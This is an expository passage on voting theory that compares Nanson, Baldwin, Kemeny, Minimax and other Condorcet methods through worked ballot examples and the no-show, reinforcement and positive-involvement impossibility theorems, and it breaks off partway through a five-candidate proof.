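Definitions of Nanson's method differ on whether to drop a candidate whose score equals the average. This can change the winner even with five voters. Suppose two voters rank the candidates abc, two rank them bca and one ranks them cab. Then a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1. Adding each candidate's margins gives scores of 0 for a, 2 for b and −2 for c, with an average of 0. If the method drops only c, a beats b and wins. If it drops a as well, b wins.

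The version that drops only below-average candidates fails reversal symmetry, which requires that a sole winner not win again when every ballot is reversed. When the five ballots are reversed, b has the lowest total and is dropped, a again has 0 and survives, and a then beats c and wins again. Baldwin's method fails in the same way. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011) says Nanson's method satisfies reversal symmetry, but it defines the method as dropping only below-average candidates, so the five ballots are a counterexample. The claim is true of the version that also drops candidates with average totals. A sole winner under that version must start with a positive total, which becomes negative when the ballots are reversed, so the candidate is eliminated.

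Goto and Nakada show that a candidate who loses to nobody and beats at least one rival is always among the winners under Baldwin's method and under the version that drops only candidates with below-average Borda scores. The version that also drops candidates with average scores gives the stricter protection but doesn't guarantee this.

### What the axioms say

Goto and Nakada also derive these methods from principles that do not mention Borda scores or Condorcet winners. They start with five:

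- **Neutrality.** Renaming the candidates only renames them in the result.
- **Cancellation.** If every head-to-head contest is a draw, all the candidates tie.
- **Weak Faithfulness.** If there is only one voter, that voter's favorite survives the first round.
- **Bottom Independence.** The method ranks the survivors of a round as it would if the dropped candidates had never been on the ballots.
- **Bottom Consistency.** When two separate electorates combine, any candidate whom both would drop is dropped. If both would drop exactly the same candidates, so does the combined electorate, and if one electorate ties everyone, the other decides.

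Any method that satisfies all five eliminates by Borda score and elects the Condorcet winner. This follows mainly from the last part of Bottom Consistency. The ballots abc, bca and cab treat the three candidates alike, so they must produce a tie, and adding them to an election cannot change whom the method drops first. They change all three pairwise margins and leave only each candidate's total margin unchanged, so the totals must decide who is dropped. Anyone who prefers Ranked Pairs or Schulze has a reason to reject this axiom, since those methods rely on the sizes of individual victories.

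Further axioms separate the individual methods. For Baldwin's method, Goto and Nakada strengthen Bottom Consistency to require that if the two electorates would drop some of the same candidates, the combined electorate drops exactly those candidates. The two versions of Nanson's method differ in how they treat a candidate who draws every contest. Dummy Exclusion requires dropping such a candidate in the first round, and it leads to the version that drops candidates with average scores. Dummy Retention requires keeping the candidate unless everyone ties. It leads to the other version when combined with Survival Consistency, which requires that a candidate who survives the first round in both electorates also survives it in the combined one, unless everyone ties.

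Freeman and colleagues' 2014 characterization of Baldwin's method included the Condorcet winner criterion among its axioms, whereas the 2026 result derives it. *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) gives a shorter proof, but its version of Cancellation requires a tie whenever all Borda scores are equal, which assumes part of what the longer paper proves.

### Total vote runoff

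In a November 2022 *Washington Post* column, the law professor Edward Foley and the economist Eric Maskin proposed a change to Alaska's instant runoff, which *Total Vote Runoff* (Foley 2023) describes in detail. If no candidate has a majority of first places, officials eliminate the one with the lowest Borda score, called "total votes", and repeat. Foley and Maskin acknowledge in *Condorcet Voting* (2025) that this is Baldwin's method. Stopping when a candidate has a majority of first places doesn't change the result, because that candidate is the Condorcet winner among those remaining and would win under Baldwin's method anyway.

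In Alaska's 2022 special election, instant runoff eliminated Begich, who had the fewest first-place votes. The ballot records in Foley's article give Begich 188,723 total votes, Peltola 170,490 and Palin 149,448, if a ballot that ranks neither of two candidates adds nothing to the contest between them. Total vote runoff would have eliminated Palin instead, and Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 87,669 to 79,360.

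The proposal is attractive mainly because it sounds like a small correction to a method voters already use. Foley and Maskin think the choice of fallback isn't especially important, except for its effect on strategic voting, because nearly every real election has a Condorcet winner.

### When extra support costs the winner the election

Nanson's and Baldwin's methods both fail monotonicity, as these 11 voters show:

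| Voters | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | dabc | abcd | bcad | cdab | cbad |

The totals are 3 for a, 1 for b, 3 for c and −7 for d. Both methods drop d, then c, and a beats b by 7 to 4. Now suppose the two cbad voters move a above b. Candidate a then beats b by 9 to 2, and b's total falls to −3. Nanson's method drops b and d together, while Baldwin's drops d, then b. Either way, b no longer pulls down c's total, and c beats a by 6 to 5.

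Once d is gone, the changed ballots leave a three-candidate cycle in which a beats b by 7, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1. Most Condorcet methods would elect a, who has the smallest loss. Baldwin's method elects c, and would do so even if d had never stood. Without d in the election, Nanson's method would drop both b and c and elect a. In any three-candidate cycle with no equal margins, Nanson's method elects the candidate with the smallest loss.

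### Kemeny's method

John Kemeny, a mathematician who later helped to create the programming language BASIC, proposed in 1959 to look for the best ranking of all the candidates:

1. For each possible ranking, add up the margins of the victories it reverses.
2. Choose the ranking with the lowest sum.
3. Elect the candidate at the top. If several rankings tie for the lowest sum, elect everyone who is at the top of one of them.

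In the four-candidate cycle, the best ranking is dabc. It reverses c's victory over d by 5 and b's victory over d by 1, so the reversed margins total 6. The best ranking with b at the top is bdac, with a total of 8. The best with a at the top is abcd, with 11, and the best with c at the top is cdab, with 17. Kemeny's method therefore elects d.

That same ranking also takes the fewest swaps of neighboring candidates to reach from all the ballots. The 23 ballots need 57 swaps to become dabc and 59 to become bdac. Lederer (2024) points out in *Bivariate Scoring Rules* that the method ignores how far apart a voter places two candidates, whereas the Borda count treats a wide gap as a stronger preference.

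In Kemeny's best ranking, no candidate loses to the one directly below, because swapping the two would reduce the ranking's total disagreement with the ballots. The winner is therefore always in the Smith set. If an outsider were at the top, an outsider would be directly above a member somewhere in the ranking, and every outsider loses to every member. The method is also monotonic. Moving x up one place on a ballot reduces the disagreement by one for every ranking with x at the top, and by at most one for any other ranking.

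Supporters of b can object that the total for bdac includes a reversal that doesn't involve b. Candidate b's only loss is by 3, and the other 5 comes from reversing c's victory over d. The method counts this against b because a, c and d form a cycle among themselves, and a complete ranking has to put them in some order. This is reasonable if the voters want a ranking, but harder to defend if they are filling one post. The method's supporters can point to a theorem about combining the results of separate districts that singles it out.

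### The most probable ranking

Kemeny's method also has a statistical justification. Suppose that voters are trying to identify a correct ranking of the candidates. Suppose also that each voter has the same probability p, greater than one half, of putting any two candidates in the right order, and that errors are independent. Each additional disagreement between a ranking and the ballots then multiplies that ranking's probability by (1 − p)/p, which is less than 1. If all rankings were equally probable before the vote, the most probable ranking afterwards is Kemeny's, because it has the fewest disagreements. In 1988 Peyton Young argued that Condorcet was looking for this ranking.

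With p = 0.6 in the four-candidate cycle, each disagreement multiplies the probability by two thirds. The ranking dabc has two fewer disagreements than bdac, so it is 2.25 times as probable.

But the candidate at the top of the most probable ranking is not always the one most likely to be the best. A candidate's chance of being the best is the sum of the probabilities of the six rankings with that candidate at the top. With p = 0.6, d has a 60 percent chance of being the best and b has 32 percent. With p = 0.51, b is slightly ahead, by 28.3 percent to 27.7. The lead changes when p is about 0.523. When voters do only slightly better than guessing, the candidate most likely to be the best is always the Borda winner, so the same model can support either Kemeny or Borda.

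The model suits a panel judging a question of fact, such as which bridge design is safest. It is less convincing for a political election, where voters disagree mostly because they want different things. Even on a panel, members who have read the same misleading report will not make independent errors.

### The computing cost

Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, ten in 3.6 million, and 20 in more than two quintillion. A program can avoid checking every ranking by first finding the best order for each smaller group of candidates, about a million groups when there are 20 candidates. But Lederer cites proofs from 1989 and 2005 that finding the best ranking is intractable in general, so the work is likely to grow very quickly with the number of candidates under any procedure.

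Ranking the Smith set is enough to find the winner, because all its members come before the other candidates in the best ranking. In the Govan election, this leaves six rankings of Dornan, Flanagan and Hunter to compare, instead of 39.9 million rankings of all 11 candidates. The best of the six reverses only Hunter's 21-vote victory over Dornan, so Dornan wins.

### When the winner has no answer to a loss

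All three methods can elect a candidate who is not immune, meaning that the candidate has a loss that no chain of victories is strong enough to answer. Suppose b beats d by 15 votes, c beats d by 13, d beats a by 11, a beats c by 7, a beats b by 5 and b beats c by 3. Nanson's and Baldwin's methods eliminate d, whose margins sum to −17, and then elect a, who beats both b and c. Kemeny's method also elects a, because the ranking abcd reverses one victory, d's 11-vote win over a, while the best ranking with b at the top reverses victories totaling 12 votes.

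The strongest chain from a back to d has a strength of only 7, which is too weak to offset d's 11-vote win over a. Ranked Pairs, River, Schulze and Stable Voting all elect b, whose only loss is to a, by 5 votes. d is in the Smith set, and d's margin over a is more than twice a's margin over b, though a supporter of a could object that d should not be able to keep a out after losing heavily to both b and c.

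### Who wins the four-candidate cycle

The table gives the winner under each method for the two sets of ballots from the earlier sections, which have identical margins. An entry of "a or b" means the result depends on how officials break a tie in first-place votes. With the 23 ballots alone, each of the four candidates wins under at least one method that meets both criteria.

| Method | 23 ballots | 33 ballots | Meets both criteria |
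|---|---|---|---|
| Nanson, Baldwin | b | b | Yes |
| Schulze, River | b | b | Yes |
| Black, Smith-Minimax, most wins then smallest loss | b | b | Yes |
| Kemeny, Ranked Pairs, Stable Voting | d | d | Yes |
| Split Cycle | b and d | b and d | Yes |
| Copeland | a and b | a and b | Yes |
| Condorcet-IRV, Smith-IRV, Woodall | b | c | Yes |
| Benham, Tideman's alternative | a | b | Yes |
| Bottom-two-runoff IRV | a or b | d | Yes |
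| Daunou | c | d | Yes |
| Borda, Minimax, Young, Dodgson | b | b | No |
| Instant runoff | b | c | No |
| Two rounds | a or b | c | No |
| Plurality | c | d | No |

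## Voters who stay home and districts that are combined

All Condorcet methods have two defects, whether they also meet the Condorcet loser criterion or, like Minimax, fail it. In some elections a voter would get a better result by staying home, and in others a candidate who wins in each of two districts loses when officials count the districts together.

Both defects come from the requirement to elect the Condorcet winner, not from the loser criterion. The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, and it has neither defect. An extra voter who ranks x above y gives x more points than y, so that ballot cannot lift y past x. When two districts merge, their point totals add up, so a candidate who wins both districts also wins the combined election.

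### When voting makes the result worse

Participation is the requirement that no voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying home. In 1983 Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams noticed that instant runoff violates it, and they called this the no-show paradox. In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that, with at least four candidates and 25 voters, no method that elects a single winner can satisfy participation and always elect the Condorcet winner. Keyvan Kardel lowered the number of voters to 21 in 2014, and Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) showed in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* that the exact minimum is 12.

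Particular methods fail sooner. Kemeny's method, which elects the candidate at the top of the ranking that reverses the smallest total of margins, needs only four voters:

| Voters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | adcb | badc | cbad | dcba |

Here a beats d, d beats c, c beats b and b beats a, each by 2, and the other two contests are draws. All four candidates are in the same position, so a tie-break has to choose the winner. Suppose it chooses d, whom the cbad voter ranks last. Without that voter, the ranking adcb reverses only one victory, b's over a by one vote, and every other ranking reverses more. So a wins, and the cbad voter prefers a to d. Whichever candidate the tie-break favors, one voter ranks the winner last and, by staying home, could have elected the candidate who beat the winner.

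Minimax is safe with four candidates and up to six voters, but not with seven. Start with these six:

| Voters | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | abdc | bdca | cabd | dcab |

Among six voters, c beats a by 4, b beats d by 4, a beats b by 2 and d beats c by 2. The worst loss is 2 for b and c and 4 for a and d, so Minimax elects either b or c. If it elects b, adding a seventh voter with the ballot abcd makes c the winner, because b now loses to a by 3 while c's worst loss is only 1. That voter prefers b to c. If it elects c, adding a seventh voter with the ballot dcba makes b the winner, and that voter prefers c to b. However Minimax breaks the tie, one of these voters would do better by staying home.

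### The twelve-voter proof

The general proof uses the same four rankings, with 10 voters instead of 6: 2 abdc, 3 bdca, 3 cabd and 2 dcab. Exchanging a with d and b with c leaves this set of ballots unchanged. Ruling out a and b as winners is therefore enough, because the same steps with the letters exchanged rule out d and c.

Suppose a method satisfies participation and always elects the Condorcet winner. The winning candidate must still win after a voter who ranks them first joins, or after a voter who ranks them last leaves. Otherwise that voter would get a result they prefer by staying home.

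1. Two abcd voters arrive, which makes 12. They prefer a and b to the other two, so the winner is still a or b.
2. Suppose it is a. Two bdca voters leave and one acdb voter arrives, so a must still win. But c now beats every rival by one vote.
3. So it is b. One dcab voter leaves, and b must still win. Then two cabd voters leave. If their leaving made c or a the winner, they would have gained by staying home, so the winner is b or d.
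4. Suppose it is b. Two badc voters arrive, so b must still win. But a now beats every rival.
5. So it is d. One abcd voter leaves and three dcba voters arrive, so d must still win. But b now beats every rival.

Every case leads to a contradiction, so no such method exists. The result also holds with more candidates, because one can rank the extra ones at the bottom of every ballot. If a method elected one of them, participation would require it to keep electing from that group as the voters left one by one. The last remaining voter's favorite would then have to be in that group, which is impossible.

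Brandt and colleagues found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Listing every possible set of ballots was impractical, since even seven voters would have required more than 400 billion variables. They therefore started with margin-based methods, for which the number of cases grows by only about half with each extra voter. The solver found a contradiction at 12 voters that used just 10 of the 24 possible rankings. They then searched elections made up of only those 10 rankings, without the restriction to margin-based methods, and the contradiction remained. Unlike Moulin's proof and its successors, theirs has a symmetry between a, b and d, c that halves the work.

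### What a committee of eleven can have

For four candidates and up to 11 voters, the solver produced a method that satisfies participation and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It always elects from the Smith set, so it also meets the Condorcet loser criterion. The method is a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins. That winner is a Minimax winner in 99.8 percent of the rows and a Kemeny winner in 98 percent, but 80 percent of the rows have a Condorcet winner, which the method must elect.

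Brandt and colleagues conclude that a committee of this size need not worry about members who abstain strategically, but this holds only if the committee uses their table. A committee of seven that uses Minimax can run into the paradox, and so can a committee of four that uses Kemeny's method. The table also has no known principle behind it, so a chair could not explain the result to a losing candidate except by citing the table. It covers only elections with four candidates. With five there are 120 possible rankings, too many for the solver, and the paradox may be unavoidable for even smaller committees.

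### Methods that allow ties

Moulin's theorem concerns methods that always select one winner. Split Cycle and Copeland's method often select several, which makes it less clear what counts as a worse result. An optimistic voter judges a tie by its best candidate, and a pessimistic voter judges it by its worst. The table gives the exact limits for four candidates.

| What the method must do | Possible up to | Impossible from |
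|---|---|---|
| Elect one Condorcet-consistent winner | 11 voters | 12 voters |
| Always elect a Minimax winner | 6 | 7 |
| Always elect a Kemeny winner | 3 | 4 |
| Allow ties and never harm an optimist | 16 | 17 |
| Allow ties and never harm a pessimist | 13 | 14 |
| Allow ties and harm neither | 11 | 12 |

The proof for optimists is even shorter than the one for single winners. Take the same 10 voters and suppose that a or b is among the winners. After two abcd voters arrive, a or b must still be among the winners. If a is, adding three acbd voters makes c the Condorcet winner. If b is, adding five bacd voters makes a the Condorcet winner, for a total of 17 voters. Allowing ties delays the problem by only a few voters, and the solver found that every margin-based method fails with 16 voters or fewer.

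### Three candidates

Moulin also showed that four is the smallest number of candidates for which the theorem holds. With three candidates, Minimax satisfies participation if it breaks ties by a fixed order of the candidates. Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle and Kemeny's method choose the same winners as Minimax when there are three candidates, so they satisfy participation too.

Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, studied Condorcet methods that give the same result when every ballot counts twice. They proved that, with three candidates, any such method that never leaves an optimistic voter worse off for voting must always elect from among the Minimax winners. This rules out Copeland, Black, Baldwin and the Condorcet-IRV hybrids.

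Adding three voters to the 11-voter election from an earlier section is enough to make the hybrids fail. In that election, 2 voters rank the candidates abc, 4 rank them bca and 5 rank them cab. The hybrids eliminate a, and b wins. If three more abc voters turn up, a has 5 first places, b has 4 and c has 5. There is still a cycle, so the hybrids eliminate b, and c beats a by 9 to 5. By voting, the three newcomers have changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

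Nanson's method passes or fails depending on how it treats a candidate with exactly the average Borda score. Suppose two voters rank the candidates acb, two rank them bac and two rank them cba, which produces a three-way tie. A seventh voter then joins with the ranking cab, which leaves a with exactly the average score. If the method drops only below-average candidates, it drops b, and a then beats c, so the new voter's favorite goes from tying to losing. If the method also drops a, c wins.

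### When two districts agree and the whole disagrees

Reinforcement is the requirement that if two separate electorates share winners, the combined electorate elects exactly those shared winners. Kardel found a nine-voter example that shows why no Condorcet method can satisfy it. With the letters changed, it looks like this:

| | First district | Second district | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 2 bac, 2 acb, 2 cba | 2 abc, 1 bac | all nine |
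| a against b | b by 2 | a by 1 | b by 1 |
| b against c | c by 2 | b by 3 | b by 1 |
| a against c | a by 2 | a by 3 | a by 5 |
| Winner | a, b and c tie | a | b |

The first district is a symmetric cycle, so a method that treats the candidates alike returns all three. The second has a as its Condorcet winner. Candidate a is the only winner the districts share, but b is the Condorcet winner among all nine voters. A tie-break in the first district cannot solve the problem. If the tie-break chose b, for example, a different second district of two bca voters and one cba voter would also elect b, but c would be the Condorcet winner among all nine.

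Under Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Kemeny's method, a candidate can win two districts but lose when their votes are combined, even with only 15 voters. In a district of 10, let 3 voters rank the candidates bac, 4 acb and 3 cba. Candidate b beats a by 2, a beats c by 4 and c beats b by 4, so all four methods elect a. In a district of 5, let 3 voters rank them abc and 2 bac, which makes a the Condorcet winner. When the districts are combined, b beats both a and c by 8 to 7, so all four methods elect b.

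This happens because a depends on c's win over b. In the larger district, b's win over a does not count because c's bigger win over b completes a cycle. All five voters in the smaller district rank b above c, which cancels c's win once the districts are combined, so b's win over a counts.

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, showed that such cases are not isolated. Suppose x wins some election although y beats x by k votes, and suppose the method gives the same result when every ballot counts twice. We can then count every ballot twice and add a large district in which everyone ranks x and y in the top two places and x beats y by k. Candidate x is the Condorcet winner of the new district, so x wins there too. But in the combined election y beats x by k and, if the new district is large enough, beats everyone else, so the method must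 elect y. Any cycle, whoever wins it, can be extended into a violation in this way.

### Only points methods pass

Young proved that a method for choosing winners can satisfy reinforcement, while treating all voters alike and all candidates alike, only if it gives points for positions on the ballot, perhaps with further sets of points to break ties. No such method always elects the Condorcet winner. Suppose the ballots are abc, abc, bac, bca and cab. Candidate a beats each rival by 3 to 2, but a and b are each first on two ballots, second on two and last on one, so they tie whatever the points are. Brandt and colleagues credit this example to Florian Grundbacher.

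The same five ballots give the smallest violation of reinforcement for a method that treats voters alike and candidates alike. They split into a pair, abc and bac, and a trio, abc, bca and cab. The method ties a and b in the pair and all three candidates in the trio. Reinforcement therefore requires a tie between a and b when the five ballots are combined, but a is then the Condorcet winner and must win alone.

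The limit is higher if the method does not have to treat candidates equally. For three candidates, the solver found that some versions of Minimax avoid the conflict with up to seven voters, but that it is unavoidable with eight or more. These versions break ties using an unusual set of points that Brandt and colleagues found by computer and that favors some candidates over others. In the nine-voter example, a shared winner loses altogether, which is worse than a tie becoming a single win. A Condorcet method can avoid this more serious violation with up to eight voters, but not with nine.

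### Kemeny's ranking passes, but its winner does not

The conflict disappears if the purpose of the election is to rank all the candidates. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's method is then the only one that satisfies three conditions, which Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, sets out as follows:

- **Consistency.** If two separate electorates have at least one winning ranking in common, the combined electorate chooses exactly the rankings they have in common.
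- **Neutrality.** Renaming the candidates on the ballots only renames them in the result.
- **The Condorcet property for rankings.** If a majority prefers x to y, no winning ranking places y directly above x. If x and y draw, then exchanging them where they are neighbors in a winning ranking gives another winning ranking.

Kemeny's method is consistent because a ranking's total disagreement with the ballots in a combined election is the sum of its totals in the two districts. A ranking with the lowest total in both districts therefore has the lowest total in the combined election. It is harder to prove that no other method satisfies the theorem's conditions.

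Consistency for rankings does not guarantee consistency for winners, because it applies only when two districts agree on a whole ranking, and districts that share a winner often disagree about the rest. In the 15-voter example, Kemeny's method gives acb in the larger district and abc in the smaller one. Both put a first, but the rankings differ, so the condition does not restrict the combined result, which is bac. Young and Levenglick stated the impossibility for choosing winners in the same paper.

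The theorem is therefore a good argument for Kemeny's method when the goal is to rank a list, such as grant applications that several panels have judged separately. It gives Kemeny's method no advantage over Schulze or Ranked Pairs for electing a single winner, such as a mayor or a club president.

### Leaving part of the decision to chance

One partial escape is to let the ballots determine each candidate's probability of winning and then draw lots. Germain Kreweras proposed the best-known rule of this kind in 1965. It chooses a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities that no other lottery beats. If one draws a candidate from the maximal lottery and a candidate from any other lottery, a randomly chosen voter is at least as likely to prefer the first candidate as the second. In symbols, a lottery p is maximal if, for every candidate y,

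the sum of p(x) × Margin(x, y) over all candidates x is at least 0.

The rule gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 1 and a Condorcet loser a probability of 0, so it meets both criteria. In the four-candidate cycle, the probabilities are 11/15 for b, 3/15 for d, 1/15 for a and 0 for c. For example, b loses to a by 3 and d beats a by 11, and these margins cancel when weighted by the probabilities, since 11 × (−3) + 3 × 11 = 0.

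Maximal lotteries satisfy a version of participation. Let p be the lottery if a certain voter votes and q the lottery if that voter stays home. Because q is maximal without the voter, the other voters as a group do not favor p over q. Because p is maximal with the voter, the full electorate does not favor q over p. The voter's ballot therefore cannot favor q over p, so the voter is at least as likely to prefer a candidate drawn from p as one drawn from q. Maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of reinforcement. Because margins add up, a lottery that is maximal in each of two districts is also maximal in the two combined.

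These guarantees compare only how often the voter would prefer each result, not by how much. A stronger guarantee would be that voting never lowers a voter's average satisfaction, however strongly the voter feels about each candidate, as long as those feelings fit the ranking. Brandt and colleagues proved that no lottery method that always elects the Condorcet winner can give this guarantee with four or more candidates and 12 or more voters, the same limit as for methods without chance.

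The probabilities can also look strange. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the Govan election, Hunter would have an 85 percent chance of winning because Dornan beat Flanagan by 602 votes, while Dornan would have 12 percent and Flanagan 3 percent. If Dornan had beaten Flanagan by more, Dornan's chance would have fallen. A committee that already settles ties by lot might accept that, but it would be hard to defend in a public election, where voters expect lots only after an exact tie.

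### How much the two failures matter

Neither failure can occur when every election involved has a Condorcet winner. If x is the Condorcet winner before a voter joins and y is the Condorcet winner afterward, the new ballot must have reversed the contest between them, so the voter prefers y to x. If x is the Condorcet winner in two districts, x beats every rival in both and therefore in the combined election. Supporters of Condorcet methods can fairly say that both failures come from how cycles are resolved, and that cycles are uncommon.

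Critics can reply that a voter has a right not to be harmed by an honest ballot, however rarely that happens. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took this view in 2008 when it ruled on a method of allocating parliamentary seats in which extra votes could make a party lose a seat. The judges rejected the defence that nobody could predict when this would happen. The case did not involve cycles, but the principle would apply to any voting method.

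A defender can still argue that the ballot moves each head-to-head result in the direction the voter wants. In the seven-voter Minimax election, the abcd ballot makes c win instead of b because it widens a's win over b and narrows d's win over c. The voter does prefer a to b and c to d. The harm comes from combining the head-to-head results to choose one winner, and the voter did not need to rank c above d to help a. This defense is less reassuring when the ballot harms the voter's first choice, which some Condorcet methods allow and others do not.

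Failing participation and consistency is a weak reason to reject Condorcet methods in favor of instant runoff, which fails both even with three candidates. In Alaska's 2022 special election, 5,164 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second could have elected Begich instead of Peltola by staying home. Begich was the Condorcet winner, so any Condorcet method would have elected him without these voters having to stay home.

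Plurality and the Borda count satisfy both participation and consistency, so their supporters have the stronger case on these criteria. But plurality can elect a Condorcet loser, and the Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner. Accepting those results to protect participation means that a Condorcet winner can lose in ordinary elections without a cycle, while the participation failures this avoids occur only when there is a cycle.

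Reinforcement seems the less important loss. The practical drawback is that a losing candidate could truthfully tell supporters they had won both halves of the city. But officials can still publish each district's margins and add them up, and nobody holds office for having won every district separately. The failure also appears to be rare. Brandt and colleagues cite a proof by Heilmaier (2020) that, with three candidates, very large electorates and every possible distribution of ballots counted equally, Minimax fails in 0.37 percent of the pairs of electorates that have the same winner.

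## Why no method meets both criteria, rewards first-place support and breaks ties

In the seven-voter Minimax election, adding one ballot changed the winner from that voter's second choice to their third. Many other Condorcet methods can do worse, since an added ballot can make the voter's first choice lose. Minimax never does this, but it can elect a Condorcet loser. A 2026 theorem shows that such a trade-off is unavoidable. With five candidates, a method that meets both Condorcet criteria and never makes a candidate lose by adding a voter who ranks them first must sometimes produce ties that a single extra voter cannot break.

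### Ballots that defeat the voter's favorite

A method satisfies positive involvement if adding a voter who ranks a winning candidate alone in first place never makes that candidate lose. It satisfies negative involvement if adding a voter who ranks a losing candidate alone in last place never makes that candidate win. A candidate tied for the win counts as winning.

Black's method, which elects the Borda winner when there is no Condorcet winner, violates both. Suppose 4 voters rank the candidates abc and 5 rank them cab. Candidate c has a majority of first places and wins. If two more voters join with the ballot bca, a beats b by 7, c beats a by 3 and b beats c by 1, so there is a cycle. The margins add up to 4 for a, 2 for c and −6 for b, so a is the Borda winner and is elected. The two added ballots have changed the winner from c to a, which those voters rank last.

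Next, two voters arrive with the ballot acb. They cut c's margin over a from 3 votes to 1 and turn b's one-vote win over c into a one-vote loss. Candidate c is the Condorcet winner again, so by voting, the two new voters have made their favorite, a, lose.

A margin-based method meets either both requirements or neither, because adding an acb ballot changes the margins exactly as removing a bca ballot does.

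Pérez (2001), in *The Strong No Show Paradoxes are a common flaw in Condorcet voting*, examined the Condorcet methods known at the time and found that under nearly all of them, casting a ballot can make a voter's favorite lose and can also make the voter's last choice win. Minimax avoids both failures, and Young's rule has only the first. Holliday and Pacuit list Black's method, Condorcet-IRV, Baldwin's method and one version of Nanson's method among those that fail positive involvement even with three candidates.

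Minimax passes because a voter who ranks x first reduces each of x's losses by 1. The same ballot can reduce a rival's worst loss by at most 1, so no rival can overtake x.

### Ties that one voter can break

A method satisfies resolvability if, whenever several candidates tie, adding one suitable voter can make any of them the sole winner. Nicolaus Tideman proposed the condition in 1986 and, as Holliday reports, described it as requiring that ties happen only "by coincidence". In the simplest case, a tie between two candidates, one more vote can decide the election for either of them.

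Split Cycle also produces a different kind of tie, such as the one between b and d in the four-candidate cycle. Candidate b loses to a by 3 votes but has a chain of strength 5 to answer that loss. One extra voter can at most raise the loss to 4 and lower the chain to 4, and a chain equal to the loss still answers it. Two extra voters can break the tie by raising the loss to 5 and lowering the chain to 3. If every ballot counted a thousand times, the margins would be a thousand times larger and breaking the tie would take 1,001 extra voters.

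Resolvability matters most in public elections, because election rules must determine who takes office and a tie that persists after thousands more votes is hard to attribute to chance.

### Whom a Condorcet method can elect

Positive involvement and the Condorcet winner criterion together prevent many candidates from winning. In the 11-voter election above, c beats a by 3, and c's worst loss is only by 1. Adding two voters with the ballot acb makes c the Condorcet winner, so a must lose. If a had won the original election, it would now lose after gaining two first-place votes, which violates positive involvement. A Condorcet method that satisfies positive involvement therefore cannot elect a in the original election.

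Holliday calls a candidate x *defensible* if, for every rival y who beats x, some candidate beats y by at least as much as y beats x. The name refers to a defense like the one Young gave for the Minimax winner. If there is a reason to replace x with y, there is at least as strong a reason to replace y with someone else. Immunity, the test that Split Cycle uses, is stricter because it requires a chain of victories leading back to x.

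**If any two margins are either equal or differ by more than 1, a Condorcet method that satisfies positive involvement elects only defensible candidates.** Joaquín Pérez proved this in 1995 by adapting an argument of Hervé Moulin's. Suppose x wins but is not defensible. Then some y beats x by more than k, where k is y's worst loss.

1. Add k + 1 voters who rank x first and y second. By positive involvement, x still wins.
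2. The new ballots reduce each of y's losses, none larger than k, by k + 1. So y now beats everyone except possibly x.
3. The same ballots reduce y's win over x by k + 1. That win was larger than k + 1, so y still beats x.
4. Candidate y is now the Condorcet winner and must win alone, which contradicts step 1.

Step 3 needs the condition on the margins. This condition always holds when every voter ranks every candidate without ties, because the margins are then all odd or all even.

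The method that elects every defensible candidate satisfies the Condorcet winner criterion and both positive and negative involvement. Kasper, Peters and Vermeulen (2019), in *Condorcet Consistency and the strong no show paradoxes*, identified it as the largest such method, meaning that any other must choose from among its winners. It is a poor method for choosing one person, though. In the 15-voter election where Minimax elects the Condorcet loser, all four candidates are defensible, including the loser. Choosing only defensible candidates does not guarantee positive involvement, since Ranked Pairs and Schulze both do so and still violate it.

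### The proof with five candidates

Holliday proved that no voting method satisfies the Condorcet winner criterion, the Condorcet loser criterion, positive involvement and resolvability. The proof starts from 219 voters:

| Voters | 69 | 64 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | daceb | ebacd | bcaed | cdeba | dbace | edcba |

Groups of voters then arrive or leave, producing four more elections. Twenty-six adbec voters arrive, 7 daceb voters leave, 23 bdeac voters arrive, and 7 dbace voters leave. The table gives all the margins.

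| Margin | First: 219 voters | Second: 245 | Third: 238 | Fourth: 261 | Fifth: 254 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | −81 | −55 | −62 | −85 | −78 |
| a over c | 83 | 109 | 102 | 125 | 118 |
| a over d | 1 | 27 | 34 | 11 | 18 |
| a over e | 47 | 73 | 66 | 43 | 36 |
| b over c | 37 | 63 | 70 | 93 | 86 |
| b over d | 1 | −25 | −18 | 5 | 12 |
| b over e | −91 | −65 | −58 | −35 | −42 |
| c over d | 41 | 15 | 22 | −1 | 6 |
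| c over e | 87 | 61 | 54 | 31 | 24 |
| d over e | −5 | 21 | 14 | 37 | 30 |

The argument depends on which candidates are defensible in the first, third and fifth elections, and a list of the candidates' worst losses is almost enough to identify them.

| Worst loss of | First | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 81, to b | 62, to b | 78, to b |
| b | 91, to e | 58, to e | 42, to e |
| c | 83, to a | 102, to a | 118, to a |
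| d | 41, to c | 34, to a | 18, to a |
| e | 87, to c | 66, to a | 36, to a |

In the first election, b lost to e by 91 and e's worst loss is 87, so b is not defensible. Neither is e, which lost to c by 87 when c's worst loss is 83, nor c, which lost to a by 83 when a's worst loss is 81. Candidate a is defensible because it lost only to b, by 81, and b has a larger loss. That leaves a and d. The same check leaves b and d in the third election and only d in the fifth, where e drops out because it lost to d by 30 and d's worst loss is 18.

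Now suppose that some method satisfies all four conditions.

1. In the first election, only a and d are defensible. Candidate d loses to everyone, so the loser criterion rules d out and a wins alone.
2. The 26 adbec voters arrive. By positive involvement, a is still a winner. If a shares a tie, resolvability provides one more voter who makes a the only winner, and that voter stays for the rest of the argument.
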